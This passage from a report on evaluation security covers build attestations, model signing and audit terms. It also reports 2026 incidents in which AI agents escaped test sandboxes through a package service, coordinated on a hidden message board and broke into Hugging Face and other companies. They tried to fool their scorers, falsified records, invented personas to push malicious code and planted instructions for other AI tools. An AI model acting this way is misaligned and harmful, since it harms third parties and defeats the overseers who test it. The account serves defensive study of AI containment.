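The evidence for two later cases is weaker. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) describes a hijacked pipeline that produced 32 malicious Red Hat packages with valid attestations on June 1, two days before an attack on 57 more packages. Red Hat said none of its official products were affected. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported that the security company CloudSEK had found valid provenance on another compromised npm package.

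The signing service can also have flaws. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes one in Sigstore that turned a single stolen token into permanent signing access. This flaw undermined the main advantage of short-lived certificates, which is that a thief soon loses the ability to sign. Chainguard, which sells secured software, found the flaw itself.

### Rebuilding a package to check it

Rebuilding software independently can expose a compromised build even when the attestation is valid. Somebody else builds the same source code on a separate system and compares the result with the published package. If an attacker added something during the original build, the two should differ.

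Solarin and colleagues studied how often a package can be rebuilt from its source code and matched to the published version without human help, using 34,005 packages. Their system looked for the right commit, rebuilt the package with standard commands, and compared the result with the published version. It accepted three kinds of match: identical files, identical contents with different packaging details such as timestamps, and identical code with different documentation or other files that don't run.

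Depending on the site, roughly 53–87% of completed rebuilds matched. These figures exclude rebuilds that never finished, and 15–42% of packages had no valid link to a source repository, so the share of all packages that matched would be lower. Most of the remaining mismatches had innocent causes, such as different build tool versions, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

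Attestations made it easier to find the right commit, but most of their apparent benefit came from the better habits of projects that publish them. An evaluator that wants others to be able to rebuild its harness should record the exact version of each build tool as well as the commit.

### What an attestation would have shown about Trivy

In the March 2026 attack on the scanner Trivy, the project's own release pipeline built the malicious version 0.69.4. According to GCVE, the attacker changed the pipeline's instructions so that it downloaded malicious source files during the build. The malicious code never appeared in the main branch. After the attack, Aqua Security promised provenance attestations for all future releases.

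A valid attestation for release 0.69.4 would have named the right repository and workflow, so an automatic comparison of those would have passed. It would also have named the commit, where a user could have seen the altered build instructions but not the malicious code. The author's name on the commit was forged. Few people would have investigated the commit in the three hours before the maintainers removed the release.

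Build L3 would probably not have stopped the release either, because the service would still have run the altered instructions in isolation and recorded them accurately. Source L4 would have been more useful, since a user could have rejected any commit that a second person had not approved.

However, the attacker triggered the release through aqua-bot, an automated account. SLSA allows projects to exempt trusted automated accounts from two-person review, as long as no single person can control them. If Trivy's maintainers had given aqua-bot such an exemption, the attacker would have inherited it.

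Rebuilding with standard commands rather than the attacker's instructions would have exposed the change. Homebrew, a package manager for Mac and Linux, builds its official version of Trivy from source, and people who installed that version were safe.

Attestations would have worked much better against the container images that followed on March 22. The attacker uploaded these directly to Docker Hub with stolen credentials, and no matching release existed on GitHub. A user who required provenance from Trivy's pipeline would have rejected them. As with Ultralytics, checking attestations would have exposed uploads that bypassed the pipeline, but not malicious releases built through it.

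The moved trivy-action tags fall under SLSA's Source track, which requires projects to stop anyone from moving or deleting a tag. An attestation for the scanner would not have protected pipelines that use the action, because they fetch its source code by tag. The fake commits lacked the signatures that GitHub had put on the originals, but a pipeline that simply follows a tag does not check for them.

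Signing times were useful after the attack. The maintainers had published Trivy 0.69.2 before they turned on immutable releases, so people who had that version needed to know whether their copy was genuine. The advisory told them to verify the signature and look up its time in the public log. That time was March 1, 18 days before the attack. The attacker had copied old dates onto the fake commits, which is easy because Git accepts any date. The attacker could not backdate a log entry in the same way, because the log's operator sets the time of each entry.

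The time mattered because the signer's identity may not have distinguished the good version from the bad one. The advisory lists a signature among the files of the malicious 0.69.4 release, so a check that accepted any signature from Aqua's repositories would probably have accepted that release.

The signature's date of March 1 shows that the file predates the March 19 attack, but not that it predates the attackers' first intrusion into the project in late February. Users still had to trust the maintainers' conclusion that nobody had tampered with a release in between.

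### Signing a model and recording its training

The same methods work on model files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in 2025. Large models often consist of many files, so the tool hashes each one, lists the hashes, and signs the list, either through Sigstore or with an ordinary key. A user can then detect a changed, missing or extra file.

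A signature covers only the signed files. If a service like Hugging Face's converter saves the model in a new format, the hashes change and the old signature no longer applies. The owner then has to sign the new files, and could unknowingly sign weights that were altered during conversion. Before signing, the owner should load both versions and check that the weights are the same.

The signature also doesn't show how the developer trained the model. In principle, training resembles a software build, with data, code and starting weights as the source and the final weights as the package. A signed record could list the hashes of all of these. But repeating the training to check the record would be extremely expensive for an outsider if the model is a frontier model, and small differences in the order of calculations can change the final weights even with the same data.

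Under one proposal, the developer would save checkpoints throughout training, along with hashes of the data used between them. A checker could then rerun a few short stretches of training and see whether each result nearly matches the saved checkpoint. This would make it harder to fake a training record, but the checker would need access to the weights and data, which creates security risks.

Fine-tuning is easier to record because the dataset is usually smaller and the result may be a small add-on file. The record should include the hash of the original weights, since the add-on may behave differently with other weights. A hash of the data identifies the dataset but doesn't show whether it is safe, because an attacker could have poisoned the data before the developer hashed it.

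The Cambridge prototype described in *Attestable Audits* already produces this kind of record for evaluations. Its enclave signs a statement linking the model, the test and the result. Most evaluations don't run in enclaves, so an auditor's own signature is the more practical starting point.

### A signed audit report

Suppose an auditor finishes testing a model on June 1 and signs a report listing four fingerprints. On September 1, a regulator asks what the developer is now running. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened.

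| Component | In the signed report | In use on September 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4e91… | 4e91… | Same |
| System prompt | b07c… | 52da… | Different |
| Safeguards, including filter settings | 19f3… | 19f3… | Same |
| Evaluation harness | c6a8… | Not part of the product | Keep for repeat tests |

The regulator learns that the system prompt has changed since the audit and that the weights and safeguards have not. The hashes don't show how much the prompt has changed, because correcting one comma changes the hash as completely as deleting an instruction to refuse dangerous requests. To find out, the regulator has to read both prompts or ask the auditor to do so. Another evaluator can use the harness's hash to confirm that it is repeating the same test.

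The comparison is only as reliable as the third column. If the regulator relies on the developer to say which hashes are in use, a dishonest developer can copy them from the report. Instead, an inspector could compute them on the developer's servers, or an enclave could report what it has loaded. The regulator could also compare the public service's output signature, of the kind Finlayson and colleagues described, with one the auditor recorded. This is less exact than comparing hashes, but it doesn't rely on the developer to report what is in use.

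The auditor also has to decide what to hash. Many system prompts include the current date, so a hash of the full text would change every day. Hashing the template with the date left blank avoids this. If a developer runs several versions at once, for example for different countries, the report should cover each one or state which it leaves out.

Publishing a fingerprint can leak a secret that is easy to guess. A filter threshold between 0.00 and 1.00 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash all of them and see which one matches. The auditor can prevent this by appending a long random number to the secret before hashing and giving that number only to the regulator.

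A public log entry could also reveal that an unreleased model exists and who is testing it. To avoid this, the auditor could log a hash of the whole report plus a random number, under an identity that doesn't name the developer. The entry would establish the report's date without disclosing its contents, and the auditor could publish the report after the model's release.

### After an update or compression

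Almost any change to a model means it no longer matches the signed report, but some changes matter much more than others. The developer, auditor and regulator can agree in advance on what each kind of change requires. The entries below are one possible set of rules.

| Change | Fingerprint that differs | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in the system prompt | System prompt | Read both versions |
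| New filter threshold | Safeguards | Repeat the tests of the safeguards |
| Same weights in a new file format | Weights | Confirm that the numbers are identical |
| Weights compressed from 16 bits to 4 | Weights | Check the record of the conversion and repeat a broad sample of tests |
| Further training | Weights | Run a new evaluation |

The change of file format is the easiest to handle. Solarin and colleagues faced a similar problem with packages that had the same contents but different packaging. If the auditor hashes the numbers in each layer as well as the complete files, the regulator can see that only the file format has changed.

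Compression makes a model's origin harder to prove because it changes almost every weight. The developer can sign a record that names the original weights, the compression program, its settings and the resulting file. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, an inspector with access to the weights can run it again and check that the hashes match, which proves that the compressed model came from the audited one.

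Proof that a compressed model came from the full version doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the Cambridge experiment, the compressed Llama model did worse on general knowledge than the full version. Compression could also weaken a model's refusals, so the auditor has to test for both. If the developer plans to sell only the compressed version, it would be simpler to give the auditor that version from the start.

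Frequent updates can make an audit report out of date before it appears. If a developer changes the system prompt or filters once a week and an audit takes four weeks, the product will have changed about four times by then. The developer can sign a short record of each change and send it to the auditor, who can repeat the relevant tests and sign an update to the report. This is better than freezing the product for a month, which would delay urgent safety fixes.

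### Copied keys and stolen weights

Signatures and fingerprints would not have stopped most of the credential thefts described earlier. Someone who copies an API key does not alter the model, the harness or the report, so every fingerprint still matches while the thief uses the model. Short-lived keys and narrow permissions limit the damage from a stolen key.

Signatures don't keep weights secret either. A stolen copy has the same hash as the original, so the developer's signature on it remains valid. A thief could use the signature to convince a buyer that the weights are genuine.

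## When the model under test attacks its surroundings

Nearly all the attackers described so far were people, but in 2026 AI developers and evaluators found that some of the models they were testing had collected credentials, reached the internet, broken into other organisations' systems and tried to interfere with their own scoring. As far as anyone can tell, the models did this to pass the test.

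The models under test were working as agents, which means they ran commands on a computer, read the results and decided what to try next. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep its actions away from real systems. The developer usually switches off the filters that block hacking requests, because the evaluator wants to know what the model could do without them. The test therefore encourages a model with hacking skills to use them, and relies on the sandbox to contain its attacks.

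Giving agents open internet access during tests was less risky when models were less skilled and gave up sooner. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) used to accept that risk. AISI admits in its incident report (2026) that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The largest incident involved no outside evaluator. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), the agents had no direct internet access and could download software only through Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents apart, but they all used the same package service, which could reach the internet.

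Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to get online, and used the service as a message board. They found 14 Hugging Face credentials that were already public. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

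Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to Greenblatt's summary of an outside investigation (2026), roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with full safeguards.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents sooner.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
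| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After Artifactory failed, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
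| July 19–20 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also singles out the decision to let that run continue. The July 5–6 rebuild wiped the old message board, but the agents had made a new one by July 8. OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The scale may have been unusual, but agents had been communicating this way since May and started again a day after testing resumed.

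OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its current monitors, which read an agent's chain of thought, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had not been running such monitors on these tests. It improved the current monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do less well on a different one. An alert also needs a recipient who stops the run.

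### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

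Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for stolen solutions. Both are cheating, but the difference matters to evaluators because keeping the answers secret would not have stopped agents that could already produce the flags and wanted to learn how they were scored. OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, so the attack gained them nothing.

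Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). Some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. One agent hesitated because the attack was outside its task, then went ahead after another posted permission that it had no authority to give.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, at least one entry misrepresented what the agent had done. All of these were small trials, and they did not see any agent alter the original logs. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may be compatible, because an intact log can accurately record a misleading output. An evaluator should therefore also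 keep records that the agent cannot influence, such as network logs collected outside the sandbox.

The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the questions and dates and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The researchers say they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by its conclusions. Their work is good evidence of what the agents they investigated did that week, but it did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

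It also left out what happened on OpenAI's own systems. On July 9 an agent replaced a stored copy of trusted test software with its own version, in an attempt to get its practice target to load the replacement and become easier to attack. OpenAI found no sign that any system ran it. On July 19 agents from a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of Artifactory. That day, agents also gained control of a group of research machines. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on others' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

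Hugging Face suffered the greater known harm, but the events of July 19 are more worrying for anyone who relies on test results. However, OpenAI does not report that these agents tried to make themselves look safer or less capable.

### The open connection at Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude had broken into real organisations in six runs, across three incidents. All six runs used an environment from Irregular, a security company that builds hacking exercises for several AI developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the machines were online.

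In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. OpenAI had meanwhile reported a similar incident in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026).

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
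| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI | Kept stating that it was in a simulation | The package ran on 15 real systems; Claude then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped | Unauthorised access to that company's systems |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth | Not described in detail; Anthropic thought the incident no worse than the others |
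| OpenAI model | Broke into a website whose address matched the name of the fictional target | Apparently mistook the site for part of the test | No effect found beyond the site's own data, though Irregular's audit was unfinished |

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real site. The two descriptions may refer to the same exercise, but neither company confirms this.

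Nobody noticed any of the Claude incidents at the time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic itself did not find the January incident until August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR and discovered a set that its first search had missed. It then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

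Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs were online, so the chance that Claude will attack a real system when it has an open connection could be much higher.

OpenAI says Irregular also reported related incidents involving other, unnamed developers. Meta and Google have since confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

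### AISI's test with the internet switched on

To compare two simulated networks, AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks. Their instructions listed some systems as off limits but did not explain what they were allowed to do on the internet.

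Between July 25 and 28, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions that targeted real people or organisations or used real outside services. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI tools to find.

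Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35 (3%). The comparison is rough because the runs were not independent. One agent had left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left public. In the other, it tried to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, but the setup did not work.

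AISI's security team noticed the problem on July 28, when a general monitoring system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI told OpenAI on August 3. AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. In one, a member of the public suspected that some of the code was malicious and opened it on an isolated machine.

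### Separating the causes

| | OpenAI's own test | Irregular's environment | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No direct internet access, but a shared service offered a way out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions | Gave each agent a specific target | Said there was no internet access | Named the targets but set no rules for using the internet |
| Filters against hacking | Off | Off | Off |
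| Difficulty | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Some agents could not reach the practice target | Some instructions wrongly led agents to think the task was impossible within the rules |
| Monitoring | Network alerts, but no monitoring of reasoning | Mostly checks of a sample of transcripts afterwards | General security monitoring |

A closed network would have prevented the incidents at Irregular and AISI, but agents at OpenAI found a way out of one.

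Reduced safeguards contributed in every case. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three Claude incidents it studied in depth. But an evaluator can't leave those filters on when measuring what the model can do without them. Other safeguards are easier to keep. OpenAI found that running its models with the software and standing instructions it uses in its products could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An evaluator could probably tell an agent to stay within bounds and still measure most of its hacking ability.

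Unclear instructions also contributed, but clearer ones helped some models more than others. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued much less often. Mythos 5 mostly continued when the evidence that the systems were real became clearer, and stopped only when it became unmistakable. Falsely telling an agent that it has no internet access may be worse than saying nothing, because this gives the agent a reason to dismiss evidence that its targets are real.

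All three settings included tasks that agents couldn't complete as intended. At OpenAI, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. This suggests many agents looked for another route because they were stuck. AISI found that being stuck did not fully explain the behaviour, because some of its agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

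The last cause is the model's own conduct. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions its developers did not intend. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

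The later reading is better supported because it is based on experiments, rather than on what the models said they believed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs from the Mythos 5 incident, one at a time, and the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. Anthropic had also been encouraged in July because its research model stopped when it realised its target was real. In most reruns that model kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

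OpenAI called its agents' actions misaligned and traced part of the problem to training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating or for probing the systems around them, and they did so more often as training went on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that supports this explanation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments that it could exploit by cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training. If training causes this behavior, better network settings will contain it but not remove it.

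AISI was more cautious, saying in its first report that its own test design had partly enabled the behaviour and that it could not be certain when the agents knew their actions were real. In an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. This makes misunderstanding a less convincing explanation for the behaviour.

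The two organisations also disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of better training or because they more often recognise a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's own replication can't show which explanation is right. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of its simulated runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, but the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows how they would behave if they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

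### A boundary with two owners

Using outside evaluators was not the underlying cause. OpenAI's agents broke out of OpenAI's own environment, and Anthropic found misconfigured sandboxes in its internal tests too, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. Too few cases are public to say whether tests are safer when run by a developer or by an outside evaluator.

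Outside testing adds a boundary that two organisations have to set up together. Anthropic wrote instructions telling Claude it was offline, but the machines Irregular supplied were online. Each had reason to think the other's half was correct. Either could have found the mistake by checking for a connection before the first run. Anthropic says its security work had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

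One evaluator's mistake can also affect several developers. Anthropic discovered the problem in Irregular's environment and told Irregular on July 27. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If Anthropic had not searched its old transcripts, OpenAI's models might have kept running in the same environment.

That search was possible only because Anthropic had the transcripts. Under zero data retention, the evaluator has to do the monitoring. An evaluator that sees only final answers cannot monitor the model's reasoning, which is another practical reason to give evaluators the chain of thought.

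Monitoring a model's reasoning isn't enough by itself. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's explanations led it to classify the targets as simulated. Network monitoring doesn't depend on the model's explanations. AISI discovered its incident through a traffic alarm not designed for the purpose, and an alarm monitoring each test as it ran could have reacted sooner.

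An evaluator also has secrets to protect from the model. If the sandbox contains the evaluator's key to a developer's unreleased model, the agent may find that key. The evaluator can instead keep the key out of the agent's reach, on a separate machine that passes requests to the model.

### Pauses, reviews and new rules

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on July 20, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. It also paused a type of training on its newest models, and its largest planned run of that type was still on hold in late August. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff confirmed on June 27 that the activity was real, so the rule might have stopped that run if the system had rated the alert that severe.

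On August 4 OpenAI also announced a review of its third-party testing. The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test and how to report incidents, but the announcement did not yet set any standards. OpenAI planned to bring together other developers, government institutes and evaluators. Irregular had paused the affected evaluations and was preparing a white paper on how to contain such tests, and OpenAI planned to contribute to it.

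Anthropic moved faster to specific rules. It paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and by August 31 had resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to these practices:

- Run the test without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
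- Confirm that someone could solve each task as intended.
- Write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop the run if it goes out of bounds.

Most of these measures address a failure that had already happened. They are a lot of work for a small evaluator, particularly the supervised escape attempts and live monitoring. Developers could reduce this work by sharing tested sandboxes and monitors, though a flaw in a shared sandbox would affect everyone who used it.

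AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and staff will have to justify internet access for each test. It also planned an outside review by METR. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. According to The Decoder, METR has called on developers to log all such incidents and investigate the causes of the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers.

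Better containment will not remove the risk. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that developers could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. OpenAI's package service was a safer substitute for open internet access, but the agents escaped through it. An evaluator can avoid that weakness by copying the necessary tools into the sandbox beforehand and connecting no outside service except the model. This makes the test less realistic, because a human attacker can look things up and download new tools. If a test needs the open internet, Anthropic says it will first work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

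## Security terms for third-party audits

The practices that Anthropic set out in August 2026 apply only to the organisations that agreed to them. No law specifies in detail how a developer and an outside evaluator must protect each other's secrets. Most of the terms come from contracts, voluntary codes and expert recommendations, and they vary a lot between companies.

### What European and Californian law require

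The main binding law, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not itself require developers to use outside evaluators.

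The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 goes further, but signing it is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must do so another way. A signatory that ignores the Code's terms therefore doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses the simplest way to show compliance.

Hurel and colleagues point out that signatories to the Code promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to the model's internal components and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal while so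 few organisations can do this work.

The Code also requires outside evaluators to have suitable information security and to agree to protect confidential information. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's test questions and the model's answers without permission. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who study released models in good faith, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

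Each signatory must state which attackers its model security is intended to withstand, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. Expected measures include recording everywhere the weights are stored, encrypting them, reviewing any software that can access them, and running background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights. A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims.

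These two sets of promises can conflict. A developer that gives evaluators less access can say that it is protecting the model, and the Code has no rule for deciding when that reason is good enough.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they use outside assessors, though it does not require them to use any. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of both this law and the EU Code.

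Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a newer American pledge, promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

### How much an audit can establish

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, has published guidance on third-party assessments. According to Hurel and colleagues' summary, outsiders can confirm that a developer's evaluations were sound, test its claims with independent methods, or supply skills and staff it lacks. The Forum sees these assessments as an addition to the developer's internal work.

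The access an outsider needs depends on which of these jobs they do. To confirm an evaluation, an assessor needs the developer's transcripts and scoring code, but may need little use of the model. To run independent tests, an assessor needs the model, often without its safeguards. All three jobs concern tests of the model, and none involves checking whether the company follows its own safety rules.

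*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes auditing the whole company and warns against judging it by one component. An auditor might find that a company's main product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model, or approve a secure public API while the company stores its model weights carelessly. The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which express how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions.

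| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the audit can detect | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with chain of thought, logits and filters on or off; a little internal information | Some of the company's errors about that system | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; staff interviews | Errors in wider company practices | Expected by mid-2026, with investment in protecting trade secrets |
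| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any concern | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Active attempts to deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |

These levels are easy to confuse with Charnock's access levels, which measure how deeply an evaluator can see into a model. For example, an AAL-1 audit includes logits, which are not part of AL1, the lowest access level. A contract that specifies "level 1" should also name the scale.

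Each higher assurance level also exposes more secrets. An AAL-2 auditor reads internal documents and interviews staff, so security measures designed for API keys no longer cover most of what the auditor learns. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. This seems a sensible compromise. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organizations would gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

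### RUSI's recommended controls

Hurel and colleagues sort their controls into technical, procedural and contractual ones. They make the developer responsible for all the technical controls, while the developer and evaluator share the contractual ones and nearly all the procedural ones. The exception is capability reconstruction, where the developer alone decides who needs to know what and reviews the evaluator's queries.

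No control is the evaluator's sole responsibility, which is a weakness. A developer can require multifactor authentication for its own systems but cannot turn it on for the evaluator's cloud account. The attacker who stole METR's key in March 2026 got it from a researcher's personal cloud machine, where only METR or the researcher could have fixed the login check.

The paper doesn't rank the controls by how well they work. The table below compares the main controls with the incidents and measurements in earlier sections, and its last column is a judgement.

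| Control | Type | Responsible | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials that expire automatically | Technical | Developer | Strong: most keys that worked in 2022 still worked in January 2026 |
| Least privilege | Technical | Developer | Strong: one contractor's account reportedly opened Claude Mythos Preview to outsiders |
| Enclaves or other systems that prevent export of weights | Technical | Developer | Moderate: LLaMA and a Mistral model leaked after outsiders received the files, but no enclave is known to have stopped a theft |
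| Sandboxed fine-tuning | Technical | Developer | Expert judgement: no known evaluator has tampered with a deployed model |
| Watermarks in the model's output | Technical | Developer | Expert judgement |
| Monitoring for unusual activity | Procedural | Joint | Strong, if someone acts on the alert: AISI stopped its runs within an hour, but OpenAI let a flagged run continue |
| Vetting and screening of people | Procedural | Joint | Weak: the LLaMA leak followed Meta's approval of the recipients |
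| Checklists for ending access | Procedural | Joint | Moderate: overdue secrets are common in company systems, but nobody has measured this among evaluators |
| Prompt notice of incidents | Contractual | Joint | Strong: OpenAI learned of the fault in Irregular's environment because Anthropic had reported it to Irregular |
| Security assessment before access | Contractual | Joint | Expert judgement |
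| Deletion of data and bans on logging for distillation | Contractual | Joint | Expert judgement: copiers buy transcripts, but no public case involves an evaluator's |

Controls that rest on expert judgement may still be worthwhile. Sandboxed fine-tuning, for example, costs little and prevents harm that would affect every user of a model. But if the budget is limited, expiring keys and narrow permissions should take priority over watermarks.

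The list has two gaps that matter more than any ranking. It has no control for the software in an evaluator's build pipeline, although the attack on Trivy showed how attackers can use a trusted scanner to steal keys. It also doesn't cover cutting an agent off from the internet during a test. RUSI held its workshops before either problem became prominent. Hurel and colleagues recommend updating their framework with data from real evaluations, and the incidents of 2026 provide some of it.

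### Evaluators in the developer's offices

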